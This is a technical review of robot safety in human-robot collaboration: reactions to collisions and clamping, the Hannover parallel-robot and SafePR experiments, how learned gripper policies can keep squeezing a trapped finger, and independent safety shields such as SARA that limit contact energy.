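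The observer's output does not identify the cause of the unexplained torque. De Luca's *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)* covers faults and collisions together, because a motor that delivers less torque than the controller commanded has much the same effect as a hand resisting the motor. For a robot that may already be failing, this is a reason to choose a reaction that does little harm if nobody is there.

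### Five ways to react

The simplest reaction is for the robot to stop and hold the position where it detected contact. This works well in open space, where the person can step away, but a hand caught against a bench stays clamped. Vorndamme and colleagues describe the rapid safety stop as the only standardized reaction to a collision, so an integrator who wants anything else has to justify it in the risk assessment.

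The robot can also switch to a mode called gravity compensation, or zero-g, in which the motors supply only the torque needed to carry the robot's own weight. A person can then push the arm away with little effort, provided the joints turn easily. But the controller's model must include the weight of anything the arm is carrying. If it omits a 2-kilogram workpiece, the arm sinks with a force of about 20 N, possibly onto the trapped hand.

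Softening the robot is less drastic. Many research robots use impedance control, which makes the robot behave as if a spring connected it to its target position. If the target is 20 millimetres beyond the surface of a trapped hand and the spring has a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, the robot presses with 40 N. Reducing the stiffness to 0.1 N/mm cuts the force to 2 N without moving the target, so the robot continues its task with less force.

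In a retreat, the controller sets a new target a few centimetres away, in the direction the outside force is pushing the robot. This doesn't require identifying which part of the robot made contact. Unlike floating, a retreat actively makes room for the hand.

The last option is to open the structure by increasing the angle between the two parts that have closed on the person. An ordinary arm could do this by straightening its elbow, and a gripper does it by opening its jaws. This is the most direct way to release the person, but the controller has to identify the two parts correctly.

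### When retreating makes a clamp worse

A retreat in the wrong direction presses harder on the person. Suppose the robot retreats 50 millimetres in a direction 120 degrees away from the way out. Its new target is 25 millimetres further into the hand, and a controller with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre can add up to 50 newtons. A 60-degree error moves the robot outwards but also drags it 43 millimetres sideways across the skin.

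The direction is hardest to estimate when a hand is caught between two links of the robot. The hand pushes on both links, but the observer estimates only the combined effect. If the pushes are nearly opposite, they largely cancel, and the small remainder may not point towards the way out.

A sign error can have the same result. Vorndamme and colleagues add a 9-centimetre step along the estimated outside force, while Škerlj and Haddadin subtract it. Both formulas could be right if one used the force on the robot and the other the force on the person. But Škerlj and Haddadin's formula for yielding to a push uses the opposite sign for the same estimate, so the subtraction may be a misprint. Their contact trials used floating, so they would not have exposed a wrong sign. An integrator should check the direction by pressing on the arm with something harmless before trusting any retreat.

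There may also be something behind the robot. An arm that backs away from one hand can trap another against a shelf, or strike the person's head. The best reaction therefore depends on where the hand is:

| Position of the hand | Reaction most likely to free it | Reaction to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| In open space | Stop, and let the person move away | A long or fast retreat |
| Under the arm, against a bench | Retreat upwards, or float with a known load | Stop and hold |
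| Between two links of the arm | Open the joint between them | Retreat without opening the joint |
| Between the gripper's jaws | Open the jaws | Retreat with the jaws closed |
| Under the arm, with an obstacle above | Float, or retreat a very short distance | A long retreat |

### The Hannover experiments

Researchers at Leibniz University Hannover compared these reactions on a parallel robot, a type in which several legs move one platform together. This robot can clamp people in its own structure. It has three legs, each with two links and a motor fixed to the base, and its platform moves in a horizontal plane. A hand can get caught between the two links of a leg, as between scissor blades.

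*Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), an earlier study of the same robot, used only one reaction, floating, and triggered it at an estimated force of 12 N. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues, 2023) added retreat, softening and opening. The robot reacted once the estimated force reached 10 N in either direction. It retreated by 50 millimetres, and opened a leg by turning the platform 5 degrees. A separate force sensor was used only to check the results.

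At about 0.4 m/s, the robot's retreat limited the force in platform collisions to 70 N, half of the 140 N clamping limit for a hand. The highest force in the clamping tests was about 60 N. The robot detected platform contacts within 40 milliseconds and ended them within another 90. Clamps ended within the same 130-millisecond total when the robot retreated or opened its structure.

Floating was less reliable, but in a collision at 0.25 m/s it ended the contact sooner, 34 milliseconds after the reaction began, compared with 74 for the retreat. The retreat was slower because its planned path started at the robot's target, which was already inside the obstacle, and the controller kept pressing until the target had left. Softening reduced this pressure. At 0.4 m/s, the softest setting ended a platform contact after 55 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the stiffest.

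In a clamping test at 0.05 m/s, however, floating did not end the contact. The robot stopped pushing, but nothing moved its links apart. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that contact persisted because of cogging, the tendency of a motor's magnets to hold it in certain positions.

The controller used two small neural networks to choose between retreating and opening. One classified the contact as a collision or a clamp, and the other identified the leg involved. The researchers trained them on contacts in some of the robot's postures and tested them in others. The first network recognised 80% of clamps and 85% of collisions, and the second identified the correct leg more than 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the robot chooses the correct leg to open in roughly 72% of clamps.

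That is far too unreliable for a safety function, but errors did less harm than expected. If the network misclassifies a clamp as a collision, the robot retreats, and in the slow clamping test a plain retreat was the fastest reaction. Adding the opening movement slowed the release. The tests therefore support retreating more strongly than using the neural networks.

### A second threshold for a harmful reaction

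Because the direction or the classification may be wrong, the Hannover controller has a second threshold. When the estimated force is between 10 and 40 N, the robot retreats or opens a leg. If the force reaches 40 N, the robot stops that reaction and floats, on the assumption that the reaction is doing harm. A retreat that pushes into somebody's hand ends soon after the force starts to climb, and the motors stop adding to the force.

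This is a sensible precaution that other robots could copy. But force alone is a crude sign of a bad reaction, because a fast collision can exceed 40 N even while the robot is retreating correctly, and the robot would then abandon a movement that was working. Floating also failed to open the clamp in the slow test, so a person may stay caught even when the fallback works as intended. The robot therefore still needs a manual release.

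The threshold might work better if the controller also monitored how the force changed. If the force is still rising some time after the retreat began, the retreat direction is probably wrong. If the force has peaked and is falling, the robot should continue. This would need testing, because the estimate lags the real force by tens of milliseconds.

### Faster contacts and SafePR

*SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) raised the speed to 1.5 m/s and addressed two dangers that the earlier experiments had left out. A retreating parallel robot can run into its own legs, or it can enter a singularity, a posture in which the motors lose control of the platform in some direction and the controller commands enormous torques. In a simulation without protection, the robot retreated into a singularity, began to oscillate, and hit both itself and the obstacle. SafePR prioritizes avoiding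 these two dangers over retreating.

It also aims the reaction more precisely. A neural network identifies which link or platform was hit. For contact on an outer link, a further calculation estimates where along the link the contact occurred. In one test, this estimate was accurate to within 24 millimetres after 50 milliseconds. The robot then moves the part that was hit away from the contact, and for a clamp it opens both joints of the robot leg involved.

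In 72 trials with a fixed traffic cone, the robot ended collisions in 25 to 125 milliseconds. Releasing a clamp took up to 300 milliseconds, and harder clamps took longer, probably because the links had closed further. All forces stayed within the ISO limits that the researchers applied.

The clamping results are less reassuring than these totals. At 0.85 m/s, a plain retreat left a clamp partly closed, although it had worked well at 0.05 m/s. This is the best argument for recognising clamps and opening the structure. The opening movement was not fully reliable either. In one trial, the force fell almost to zero after about 100 milliseconds and then rose again. Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that a person might not pull their hand out in such a short time. A release should therefore count as complete only if the structure stays open.

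They also suggest that a clamp could count as transient contact, which has double the force limit, because a real hand could slide out from between the links, unlike the fixed cone. That would permit speeds of about 2.6 m/s. The argument is weak because someone whose finger is caught at the joint, or who has frozen in pain, may not slide free. With the 140 N limit for clamping, the straight line the researchers fitted to their data gives about 1.1 m/s, though they print 0.97 m/s.

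### Results on ordinary arms

Most robots that people work beside are serial arms, whose joints follow one another from the base to the tool. Vorndamme and colleagues tested ten reactions on one such arm, a Franka. In one experiment, the arm moved down at 0.228 m/s onto a spring-loaded measuring device that imitates a hand on a table. In another, it moved up into an obstacle, and its reaction could then drive it back down onto the device, simulating the trapping of a second hand.

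Stopping and floating performed best overall, though stopping carried a risk of clamping. Retreating along the line of force caused a second contact, but its force stayed within the limits. The worst reactions, which moved the joints at a speed proportional to the push, accelerated the arm so much that it exceeded its own limits and braked in an error state. A quick release can therefore create a new hazard, so a designer should limit its speed and distance.

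The researchers also combined two reactions, letting the arm's position float while holding its orientation. This would suit the mug of hot coffee from the earlier table, since a person could push the arm away without tipping the mug.

Škerlj and Haddadin later tested floating on the same make of arm. In 30 trials, the arm pressed into a rigid surface at 0.09 to 0.26 m/s and began to float when the estimated force passed 15 N. It relieved the force in 0.122 seconds on average, about as fast as the Hannover robot, although the force first peaked well above 15 N. Floating worked here but failed in the Hannover clamp, possibly because this arm only had to back off a surface, whereas the parallel robot's links had closed around an object.

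Software can waste much of the available time. With a widely used open-source control framework, Škerlj and Haddadin measured an average delay of 210 milliseconds in switching between kinds of control, longer than the entire release in their own trials. They reduced it to about 0.01 milliseconds by preparing every reaction before the robot started moving. An assessor should therefore measure the time from contact to release on the finished robot rather than rely on the observer's speed.

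Some contacts may not need a release. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses the estimated force to decide whether an arm should stop or carry on, and includes clamping tests on a KUKA arm with torque sensors. This avoids stopping for every light touch, but the decision should also depend on how long the contact lasts.

### Model errors and friction

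The observer treats everything its model leaves out as an outside force. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) splits this estimate into the real contact force and all other disturbances. SafePR's estimate was off by up to 5 N when nothing was touching the parallel robot, so it uses a detection threshold of 10 N. A robot with a less accurate model needs a higher threshold, so it detects a trapped hand later.

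Detecting a clamped person is harder when the robot picks up objects of unknown weight. An unexpected kilogram adds a load of about 10 N, enough to be mistaken for a contact. The robot can estimate an object's weight after lifting it and update its model, but the model becomes wrong again if the object slips out or somebody takes hold of it.

Friction is a bigger problem for most arms than for the Hannover robot, whose motors drive the joints without gears. If friction in a gearbox is uncertain by 5 newton-metres, the observer cannot distinguish that error from a 10 N push half a metre from the joint. Torque sensors on the output side of the gears avoid much of this problem because they measure the load after gearbox losses.

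Many useful tasks also involve pushing on things. In one of Škerlj and Haddadin's demonstrations, the arm wipes a table with a steady force of 10 N, equal to the Hannover threshold for a collision. Vorndamme and colleagues conclude that joint sensors can separate working forces from collision forces only if the robot has an accurate model of the work or the two forces differ greatly in size. A designer can subtract the expected force from the measured force, but a hand under the sponge may produce almost the same force as the table.

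The method can also fail when there is more than one contact. SafePR handles only one at a time because its three motors do not provide enough information to separate several. A clamped person might naturally grab the robot with their free hand to pull it away, which would create a second contact that the neural networks were not trained on.

### Fingers inside a gripper

None of these experiments tested a gripper closing on a finger, and their results do not transfer easily to that case. When two jaws squeeze a finger, it pushes back on them with equal force in opposite directions. These forces cancel inside the gripper, so almost no force reaches the arm. Even a perfectly working observer on the arm could fail to detect that the jaws were crushing a finger unless the person pulled against the gripper, so the gripper needs its own sensors.

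The gripper's motor current gives an indication of the jaw force, but a less reliable one if the drive is stiff and has a lot of friction. For the self-locking screw from the previous section, which has a slope of 0.08, the torque needed to close the jaws is roughly proportional to the jaw force times the sum of the slope and the coefficient of friction. If that coefficient varies between 0.1 and 0.2 as the grease warms up or wears away, the same motor torque can produce 100 N at the jaws or about 156 N.

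Once the screw has locked and the motor has switched off, the motor current stays at zero however hard the jaws are pressing. A force sensor between the drive and the fingertips is a much better choice for such a gripper.

Even a perfect force sensor cannot distinguish a finger from an object, since 5 N on a bottle reads the same as 5 N on a finger. The position of the jaws helps. If the robot is closing on a part 30 millimetres wide and meets resistance at 45, something else is in the way and the jaws should open. This check fails if the finger is about as wide as the part, or if the robot doesn't know what it is picking up. In either case, the gripper needs to hold gently, as suggested earlier for opening jars, until other sensors have confirmed what is in the jaws.

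## How a learned policy turns a perception error into a sustained grip

A robot that runs a learned policy usually relies on a camera to confirm what is in its jaws. The camera's view gets worse as the jaws close, and many policies treat a closed gripper as a sign that the grasp has worked. If the robot briefly misidentifies a finger, it can therefore keep squeezing it for a long time.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of what a learned policy does after it grips a real person. The evidence comes from experiments with cups, blocks and drawers, and from handover trials in which touching the hand counted as a failure, so applying it to a trapped finger is an inference.

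### From a mistaken finger to a lift

Suppose a robot arm is picking small parts from a bench, and a worker reaches for the same part. The error starts when the policy treats the worker's fingertip as part of the object. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MobileH2R*, trained a mobile robot to take objects from people using a three-dimensional map that labels each point as object, hand or body. In their real-world trials, someone marked these regions in the first camera image, and a segmentation model (software that assigns pixels to objects) tracked them at 6 to 8 frames a second. The researchers report occasional segmentation errors. The robot learned from demonstrations that favoured grasps far from the hand, but this protects a finger only while the software labels it as part of the hand.

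As the gripper closes, it starts to block the cameras' view of the mistake. In the MobileH2R simulations, the robot's arm often blocked its head camera. The success rate fell by 10 to 27 percentage points without the wrist camera and by 15 to 36 without the head camera. A finger between the jaws may be hidden from both cameras, since the gripper covers one side of it and the worker's hand covers the other.

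Even a clear view may not show how hard the jaws are pressing. *PhaForce* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that a plug fully in its socket can look the same as one jammed on the rim. The visible difference between touching a hand and crushing it is just as small, since in the earlier collision model only 2 millimetres of compression exceeds the clamping limit.

The closed gripper then looks like a success. *VP-VLA* (2026) describes a model that compares two camera images to decide whether a subtask is finished. If the gripper has opened or closed between the images, the software can add a notice that the subtask may be complete. The software also tells the model to consider the images, which is sensible, but if the jaws have closed on a finger, the notice is misleading and the images may not reveal the error.

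*GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) used a simpler rule for a robot hand picking up a plastic cup. The arm lifted once the estimated grip force had stayed above 0.5 N for one second, a condition that a trapped finger would easily meet. If that never happened, the arm lifted after 18 seconds anyway. When the policy had only camera images, the hand closed without grasping the cup and the arm still lifted.

Some handover robots do not check the grasp. *HandoverSim* (Chao, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) compared several systems for taking objects from people in simulation. Some finished with a fixed script that closed the gripper and moved it towards a goal area near the robot. If a finger were in the jaws, this script would squeeze it and then pull on it.

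A policy can acquire the same behaviour from its training data. Zhou (2026), in *Boundary Fragility in Chunked Robot Manipulation and Post-Training*, studied simulated tasks in which the robot learns only on contact whether a mechanism moves freely or has jammed. The robot should push on if the mechanism moves and back off if it has jammed, but the camera images before contact are identical. Some policies trained on chunks that ran past the moment of contact learned the more common response. When Zhou ended the training chunks at that moment and had the robot replan on contact, one type of policy recovered from 88.3% of jams, up from 35.0%.

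Grasping involves a similar choice. After the jaws close, the robot should lift if it is holding a part and open if it is holding a finger, but demonstrations contain many lifts and probably no trapped fingers. The chunk that closes the jaws may therefore already include the start of the lift. Designers could end every chunk when the jaws close and require a new check before the arm moves. The policy would still need examples of letting go, perhaps with a dummy finger.

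### How policies command the gripper

Many policies can only command the gripper to open or close. *CogACT* (2024), a VLA, outputs seven numbers at each step. Six describe how the gripper should move and turn, and the seventh, 0 or 1, sets whether it is open or closed. The policy cannot command a gentler grip, so the gripper's own settings determine how hard it squeezes.

A binary command also discards uncertainty. If a model produces a value between 0 and 1 and the software rounds it at one half, a value that barely favours grasping closes the jaws just as firmly as one that strongly favours it. In the earlier example, the gripper should have opened at a 2% chance of a finger, but a binary command cannot represent that chance.

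*H-VLA* (2026) gives the two gripper states a larger role in training by teaching the model to aim for the next key action. Key actions are the frames just after the gripper opens or closes, plus the final frame. Once the jaws have closed on a part, the next key action normally comes when they open to put it down. Checking the grip is not a key action, so a robot that had closed on a finger would head for the place where the part belongs.

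Other policies command a position. PhaForce sends the gripper a width, and GIFT sends a target for each finger of the robot hand. This allows finer control, but a position command can also produce a steady squeeze. If a person's finger stops the jaws before they reach the commanded width, the controller keeps pushing, up to whatever force limit it has.

The policy's input may also not show that the jaws have stopped early. In GIFT, the policy received the last commanded hand position as input, not a measured one, so a blocked finger would not show up in that input. A designer should feed the measured jaw position to both the policy and a simple check that does not depend on the policy.

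How long a command lasts depends on the software between the policy and the gripper. Some drivers might need the close command repeated at every step, while others could latch it, holding it until a different command arrives. A latched command keeps the jaws shut even if the policy crashes. If the driver needs repeated commands, the result depends on what the gripper does when they stop, and many grippers keep holding. There seems to be no published comparison of the two arrangements in robots with learned policies, so an integrator should stop the policy during a grasp and measure how the grip force changes.

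### Action chunks as a source of delay

Designers use action chunks partly because many policies are too slow to compute a new action at every control step, as Xue, Rigo and colleagues explain in *Tube Diffusion Policy* (2026). The delay is a particular problem during contact, when forces can change quickly.

Murugan, Zhao and Duan (2026), in *Force2Act*, give exact timings for one robot. Its main policy plans 16 actions at a time, including how hard to press, and the robot carries out 8 before planning again. At 15 actions a second, the force plan runs for 0.53 seconds without an update. (A faster layer adjusts the pressure in the meantime.)

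Suppose a gripper whose policy has the same timing closes on a finger at the start of a chunk, just after the camera has taken its image. The finger stays trapped while the chunk runs, while the model computes the next one and while the jaws open. Zhou puts the computing time for large robot models at tens of milliseconds to several seconds. If it takes 0.1 seconds, and the jaws need another 0.2 seconds to open, the total is

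0.53 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.83 seconds

The same assumptions give these totals for other chunk lengths:

| Actions carried out before the next query | Time for the chunk | Time until the jaws have opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 s | 0.37 s |
| 3 | 0.20 s | 0.50 s |
| 8 | 0.53 s | 0.83 s |
| 15 | 1.00 s | 1.30 s |

The force limit for a hand halves after the first half-second of contact. With eight-action chunks, the jaws could still be closed a third of a second after the lower limit took effect. Even a finger caught halfway through a chunk would be held for about 0.57 seconds. If the model took two seconds to compute, the worst case would increase to 2.73 seconds. The designer therefore has to keep the grip below this lower limit from the start instead of relying on the policy to reduce it. The reflexes in the previous section ended contacts within about 130 milliseconds because they did not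 wait for a policy.

The calculation also assumes that the policy detects the finger in its next image and opens the jaws. If the gripper hides the finger, the next chunk may continue the lift.

### Fast corrections that do not let go

Several research robots add a fast layer that adjusts the movement within a chunk. In Force2Act, this layer sets the pressure at every step. In a simulated task of tipping blocks upright against a wall, the robot failed in 30 of 150 trials with the main plan alone and in 10 with the fast layer.

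However, this layer is meant to maintain contact. To drag an object without slipping, a tool has to press harder as the sideways load increases, and the layer learned this from demonstrations. One learned rule sets the pressing force at about 5.8 times the sideways load, plus 1.2 N. If the tool were dragging a hand along a bench and the hand resisted with 5 N, this rule would call for about 30 N of pressing force. The main plan also scales its force to the force it has recently measured.

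That is right for a heavy block but wrong for a hand. The robot caps its commanded force at 60 N, which is below the clamping limit, but nobody has shown that this software cap is as reliable as a safety function must be. Murugan and colleagues tested only rigid contacts, so it is unclear which rule the robot would apply to a hand.

PhaForce plans 6 times a second and makes small corrections to the movement 24 times a second. If a plug sticks badly, the robot has to back off and try again, and Wang and colleagues leave that decision to the slower planner. In *Tube Diffusion Policy*, the fast corrections keep the robot close to its original plan, and opening the jaws in the middle of a lift would be a large departure from that plan.

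A high correction rate therefore does not show that a robot can release someone quickly. The assessor needs to find out which layer can open the gripper and how often that layer gets new information.

### When long chunks help

Long chunks are hard to give up because robots often perform better with them. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues investigated why in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026). They trained policies on four simulated tasks, including attaching a table leg and fitting a gear, and varied how many actions the robot carried out before it looked again.

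Their explanation is that many policies have no record of what they have already done. A person demonstrating a task may rely on memory to pause, line up a part several times and then insert it. A policy that receives only the latest one or two camera frames cannot tell how long a pause has lasted, so it may keep waiting or repeat the alignment indefinitely. A long chunk gets it past this point by committing it to one course of action.

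To test this, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrator with a program whose next move depended only on what the policy could observe. With this program's demonstrations, the best policies took a new observation after every action. When they added pauses and repeated alignments to the program for the table-leg task, longer action chunks became useful again.

Compounding errors, the small mistakes that carry a robot into situations its training did not cover, had only a small effect when the policy had 200 or more demonstrations, although limiting them had been the usual explanation for the benefit of long chunks. Three rounds of extra training on corrected failures also barely changed the best chunk length. Compounding errors did matter with only 100 demonstrations, when the policy did best with four actions at a time even if it learned from the simple program.

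Giving the policy a longer history removed most of the need for long chunks. On the table-leg task, policies with 16 or 20 frames of history did best when they took a new observation after every one or two actions. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with pauses, the best of these policies succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two frames of history.

The researchers found the same pattern on real robots that tipped a single pill from a bottle or slid a slip of paper into a small bag:

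| Task | Frames of history | Success with 2 actions per query | Success with 8 actions per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the improvement in the best result, from 75% to 90% for the pill, could be chance. The reversal is more convincing because it appears in both real tasks and agrees with the simulations. More history did not always help, since both of the best results fell to 75% with 12 frames.

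Designers may be able to shorten the delay before a policy looks again without losing performance, which could free a gripped finger sooner. A policy with a longer history also has the information to detect that a grasp has lasted unusually long. But the study measured success at handling objects, and a policy that looks again after every action can still mistake a finger for a part each time.

Zhou argues that long chunks are harmless while the arm moves through free space and fail mainly around contact. Shortening them only near contact would save computing time. This is reasonable for a drawer whose position the robot already has, but a person can put a hand in the way at any moment, so frequent checks throughout the movement are safer near people.

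### Gripping without touch

Sarusi's experiments with the plastic cup show what a policy can miss without touch. A person performed the task wearing a glove that recorded finger positions and fingertip forces. Sarusi then trained two policies on the same recordings, one with the force readings and one with zeros in their place. The robot hand had no touch sensors, so the system estimated its grip force from motor currents.

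Both policies grasped and held the cup in all 25 of their trials, so the success rate does not reflect the difference in how hard they gripped. The policy without force readings had no input that indicated when the grip was firm enough. It typically held the cup at an estimated 2.55 N, compared with 1.20 N for the policy with force readings.

Neither grip would be likely to injure a finger, since even 2.55 N is less than 2% of the clamping limit for a hand. The force estimates are also approximate and stop rising near 5 N, so the experiment could not measure the peak force as the hand closed. The trials, which used one cup in one position, support the claim that a policy without touch can squeeze harder than it needs to, but a stronger gripper would not necessarily double its force in the same way.

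Force readings do not help much if the policy gets them too late. Sarusi's policies carried out 100 actions per chunk. If the robot ran at 30 actions a second, more than three seconds would pass before a new force reading could change the plan.

A policy can also receive force readings without controlling the force. Murugan and colleagues tested an earlier model, ForceVLA, that takes force as an input but outputs only movements. It failed all 150 block-tipping trials. On a real robot, it inserted a plug in 13 of 20 trials, but in most of those it stopped short of the demonstrated depth while pushing hard against the socket.

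Motor signals from the gripper may provide some of the missing information. *MIM-VLA* (2026) uses their recent history to help a VLA control its gripper without a calibrated force sensor. A finger yields differently from a steel part, so this history might help distinguish them, but that would need testing on something that resembles a finger. Friction in the drive can also distort the signals, as described earlier.

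Soft fingertips add a further delay. In Zhou's simulated drawers, the gripper's pads absorbed the first tenth of a second of pushing, so the robot could not yet judge the drawer's resistance from the movement. The same experiments show how a position target can build up force. When the robot kept its target beyond the point where the drawer had shut, the force on the end stop peaked at 452.9 N. When it tested the resistance first and withdrew the target once the drawer had shut, the peak fell to 183.6 N. These forces acted on a rigid stop, not a hand, but a gripper that keeps aiming for a closed position has the same basic problem.

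### Contact with the hand in handover tests

Handovers from a person to a robot provide the closest evidence on fingers, because the gripper has to close next to them. HandoverSim uses recorded movements of ten people picking up and offering 20 kinds of object. A trial fails if any part of the robot touches the hand. MobileH2R also counts contact with the person as a failure, and it adds whole-body movement, such as sitting down or running. The two benchmarks produced these results in simulation:

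| Source | Robot and test | Success | Contact with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Motion planner that ignores the hand | 62.5% | 27.8% |
| Chao and colleagues | System that reacts to the person's movement | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Chao and colleagues | Learned policy that waits for the hand to stop | 50.0% | 4.9% |
| Chao and colleagues | The same policy without waiting | 36.8% | 9.0% |
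| Wang and colleagues | Learned policy, simple movements | 63.8% | 6.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same policy, complex movements | 53.4% | 20.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same policy, recorded hand movements | 77.8% | 5.6% |

In another HandoverSim test, with people whose recordings were not in the training set, the planner that ignores the hand touched it in a third of trials. Chao and colleagues gave every system accurate positions for the hand and the object, so the contacts came from planning and control, not camera errors. The learned policy's 4.9% contact rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the policy often missed the object before getting near the hand.

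Training can reduce the risk. When Wang and colleagues used demonstrations that weren't planned to avoid the person's future positions, the average contact rate rose from 10.9% to 16.1%. It rose to 19.8% when the demonstrations weren't required to finish in front of the person.

A contact rate counts brushing a knuckle the same as closing on a finger, so it does not measure how often people would be injured. The simulated people in HandoverSim do not react to the robot, whereas a real person can pull away or turn the object to make it easier to grasp. That may partly explain why the learned policy succeeded in 80% of real handovers in an earlier study, well above its results in the simulator.

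The danger remains in real trials. In *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (2020), the robot completed 81.9% of handovers, and an observer used the safety stop in 5.7% of trials, most often because the person had moved the object after the handover began. The robot also abandoned a handover automatically if the hand came too close to the planned grasp.

A higher success rate can come with more worry about pinching. *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds* (2023) compared a new policy with an older one that succeeded less often. Six users rated their agreement with the statement "The robot was likely to pinch my hand", and the average was 2.7 for the new policy and 2.0 for the older one. Several users felt that the robot pushed too much while grasping under the new policy, and the researchers suggested adding force feedback.

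*Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) is a useful test of the camera problem because it includes grasps from above in which the person's hand is largely hidden. It counts a handover as failed if the robot pinches the hand or is about to, and the person may pull away. This is the right way to treat volunteers, but it doesn't show how long a real pinch would last.

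A simulation could test a sustained grip without hurting anyone, but HandoverSim ends each trial at the first touch, and the MobileH2R results give only the share of trials with contact. Neither measures how long the jaws would have stayed closed on a finger, or whether the policy would have opened them.

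## Limiting a learned policy with an independent safety layer

Since a learned policy may squeeze a finger and fail to detect it, a designer can put a simpler controller between the policy and the motors. This controller, often called a safety layer or shield, checks each action the policy proposes against fixed rules, then allows it, alters it or replaces it with something safer, such as a stop. The designer then only has to show that the safety layer works, whatever the policy proposes.

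Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a clear example of this arrangement. At each step, a VLA or another planner suggests 8 or 16 short action sequences. A learned model ranks them by their likelihood of advancing the task and their risk of causing a collision. The shield, which has no learned parts, removes every sequence that breaks its rules, and the robot starts the highest-ranked one left. The learned model can reorder the permitted sequences but cannot add to them.

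Zhong and colleagues argue that the simpler approach of giving the ranking model a large penalty for predicted collisions can't replace the shield, because no finite penalty is enough if the model is badly wrong about the risk. Suppose the model awards up to 1 point for progress and deducts 100 points times its estimated probability of a collision. If it estimates a 0.1% chance of hitting a hand when the true figure is 50%, it deducts only 0.1 points and may well choose that action. The worry is realistic, since their own model missed 14% of collisions in simulation. A shield that checks distances doesn't use the model's estimate.

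### Performance levels

Engineers usually rate the reliability of a machine's safety functions by performance level (PL), which ISO 13849-1 defines on a scale from a to e. At PL d, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The design must also belong to a suitable category, which describes its structure and is unrelated to the stop categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, and the system should detect such faults where reasonably practicable. Designers typically use two channels that check each other, such as two position sensors on each joint.

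The previous robot standards required PL d and category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 editions largely replace this rule with a separate default for each safety function. The default is PL d for protective stops and reduced speed, and PL c for the emergency stop. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b. A designer may depart from a default after a more extensive risk assessment.

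The required performance level (PL) depends on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and how easily they could avoid it. A force or speed limit on a strong arm tends to need PL d because the arm could break bones, people work beside it all day, and they get no warning when the limit fails.

A learned policy can hardly reach this level. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million hours takes about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do it in about four months, but the result would hold only for that version of the model and for conditions like those in the test. Adding a second channel doesn't help much either, because two copies of the same network make the same mistake about the same image.

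A safety layer is simpler and easier to analyse than a learned policy, but it can reach PL d only if its sensors and computer do too. The research prototypes described below mostly used equipment that a manufacturer would have to replace or certify.

### Checking every movement before it starts

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a safety layer that lets a robot touch people but limits the robot's energy during contact. The layer repeats its checks about every 6 milliseconds.

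The safety layer first plans one short step towards the policy's goal, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path. The robot may take the step only if both pass verification. Otherwise, it carries out the last verified braking manoeuvre. Since the robot starts at rest, it always has a verified way to stop, whatever the policy proposes next.

The shield then calculates everywhere the person could be before the robot stops, assuming that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. If the step and the braking together take 0.3 seconds, a hand could move 48 centimetres in any direction. The shield adds a margin for errors and delays in measuring the hand's position. If the robot cannot enter the resulting region, no contact is possible and it may move at full speed.

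If contact is possible, the shield checks whether the robot could clamp the person against a table or wall, or between two of its own links. It can rule out clamping when the body part cannot reach the second surface, when the gap is wider than the body part, or when the robot's link is moving away from the surface. The last check has to cover the whole link, because the nearest point may be moving away while another point approaches.

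The energy limit depends on the result and on the shape of the part that would hit the person. Thumm and colleagues used these limits for a hand:

| Shape of the robot part | Hand could be clamped | Hand can move away |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J |

In one test, the arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg. With an edged tool, such an arm could move at about 0.42 m/s near a hand that is free to move, but only 0.10 m/s where it might clamp a hand.

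Oddly, the table's energy limit for a wedge hitting a free hand is four times the limit for a blunt part. The blunt limits come from ISO, and the others come from separate experiments on skin damage. A cautious designer would not let any sharp part exceed the blunt limit.

The shield needs another rule for clamping several body parts at once. A 5-centimetre gap between the arm and a table is wide enough for one hand 3 centimetres thick, but not for two stacked hands. The shield therefore groups body parts that could touch, adds their thicknesses and applies the lowest energy limit in the group. It leaves out pairs that the robot could not clamp together, such as a person's right hand and right forearm.

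### The cost in performance

To measure how much the shield slows a robot, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stopped robot. They then simulated how far a robot doing pick-and-place work would have got among those movements. These are the results with a blunt tool:

| Safety method | Progress compared with no safety layer |
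|---|---|
| Stop if anyone comes within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone comes within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as a clamp | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

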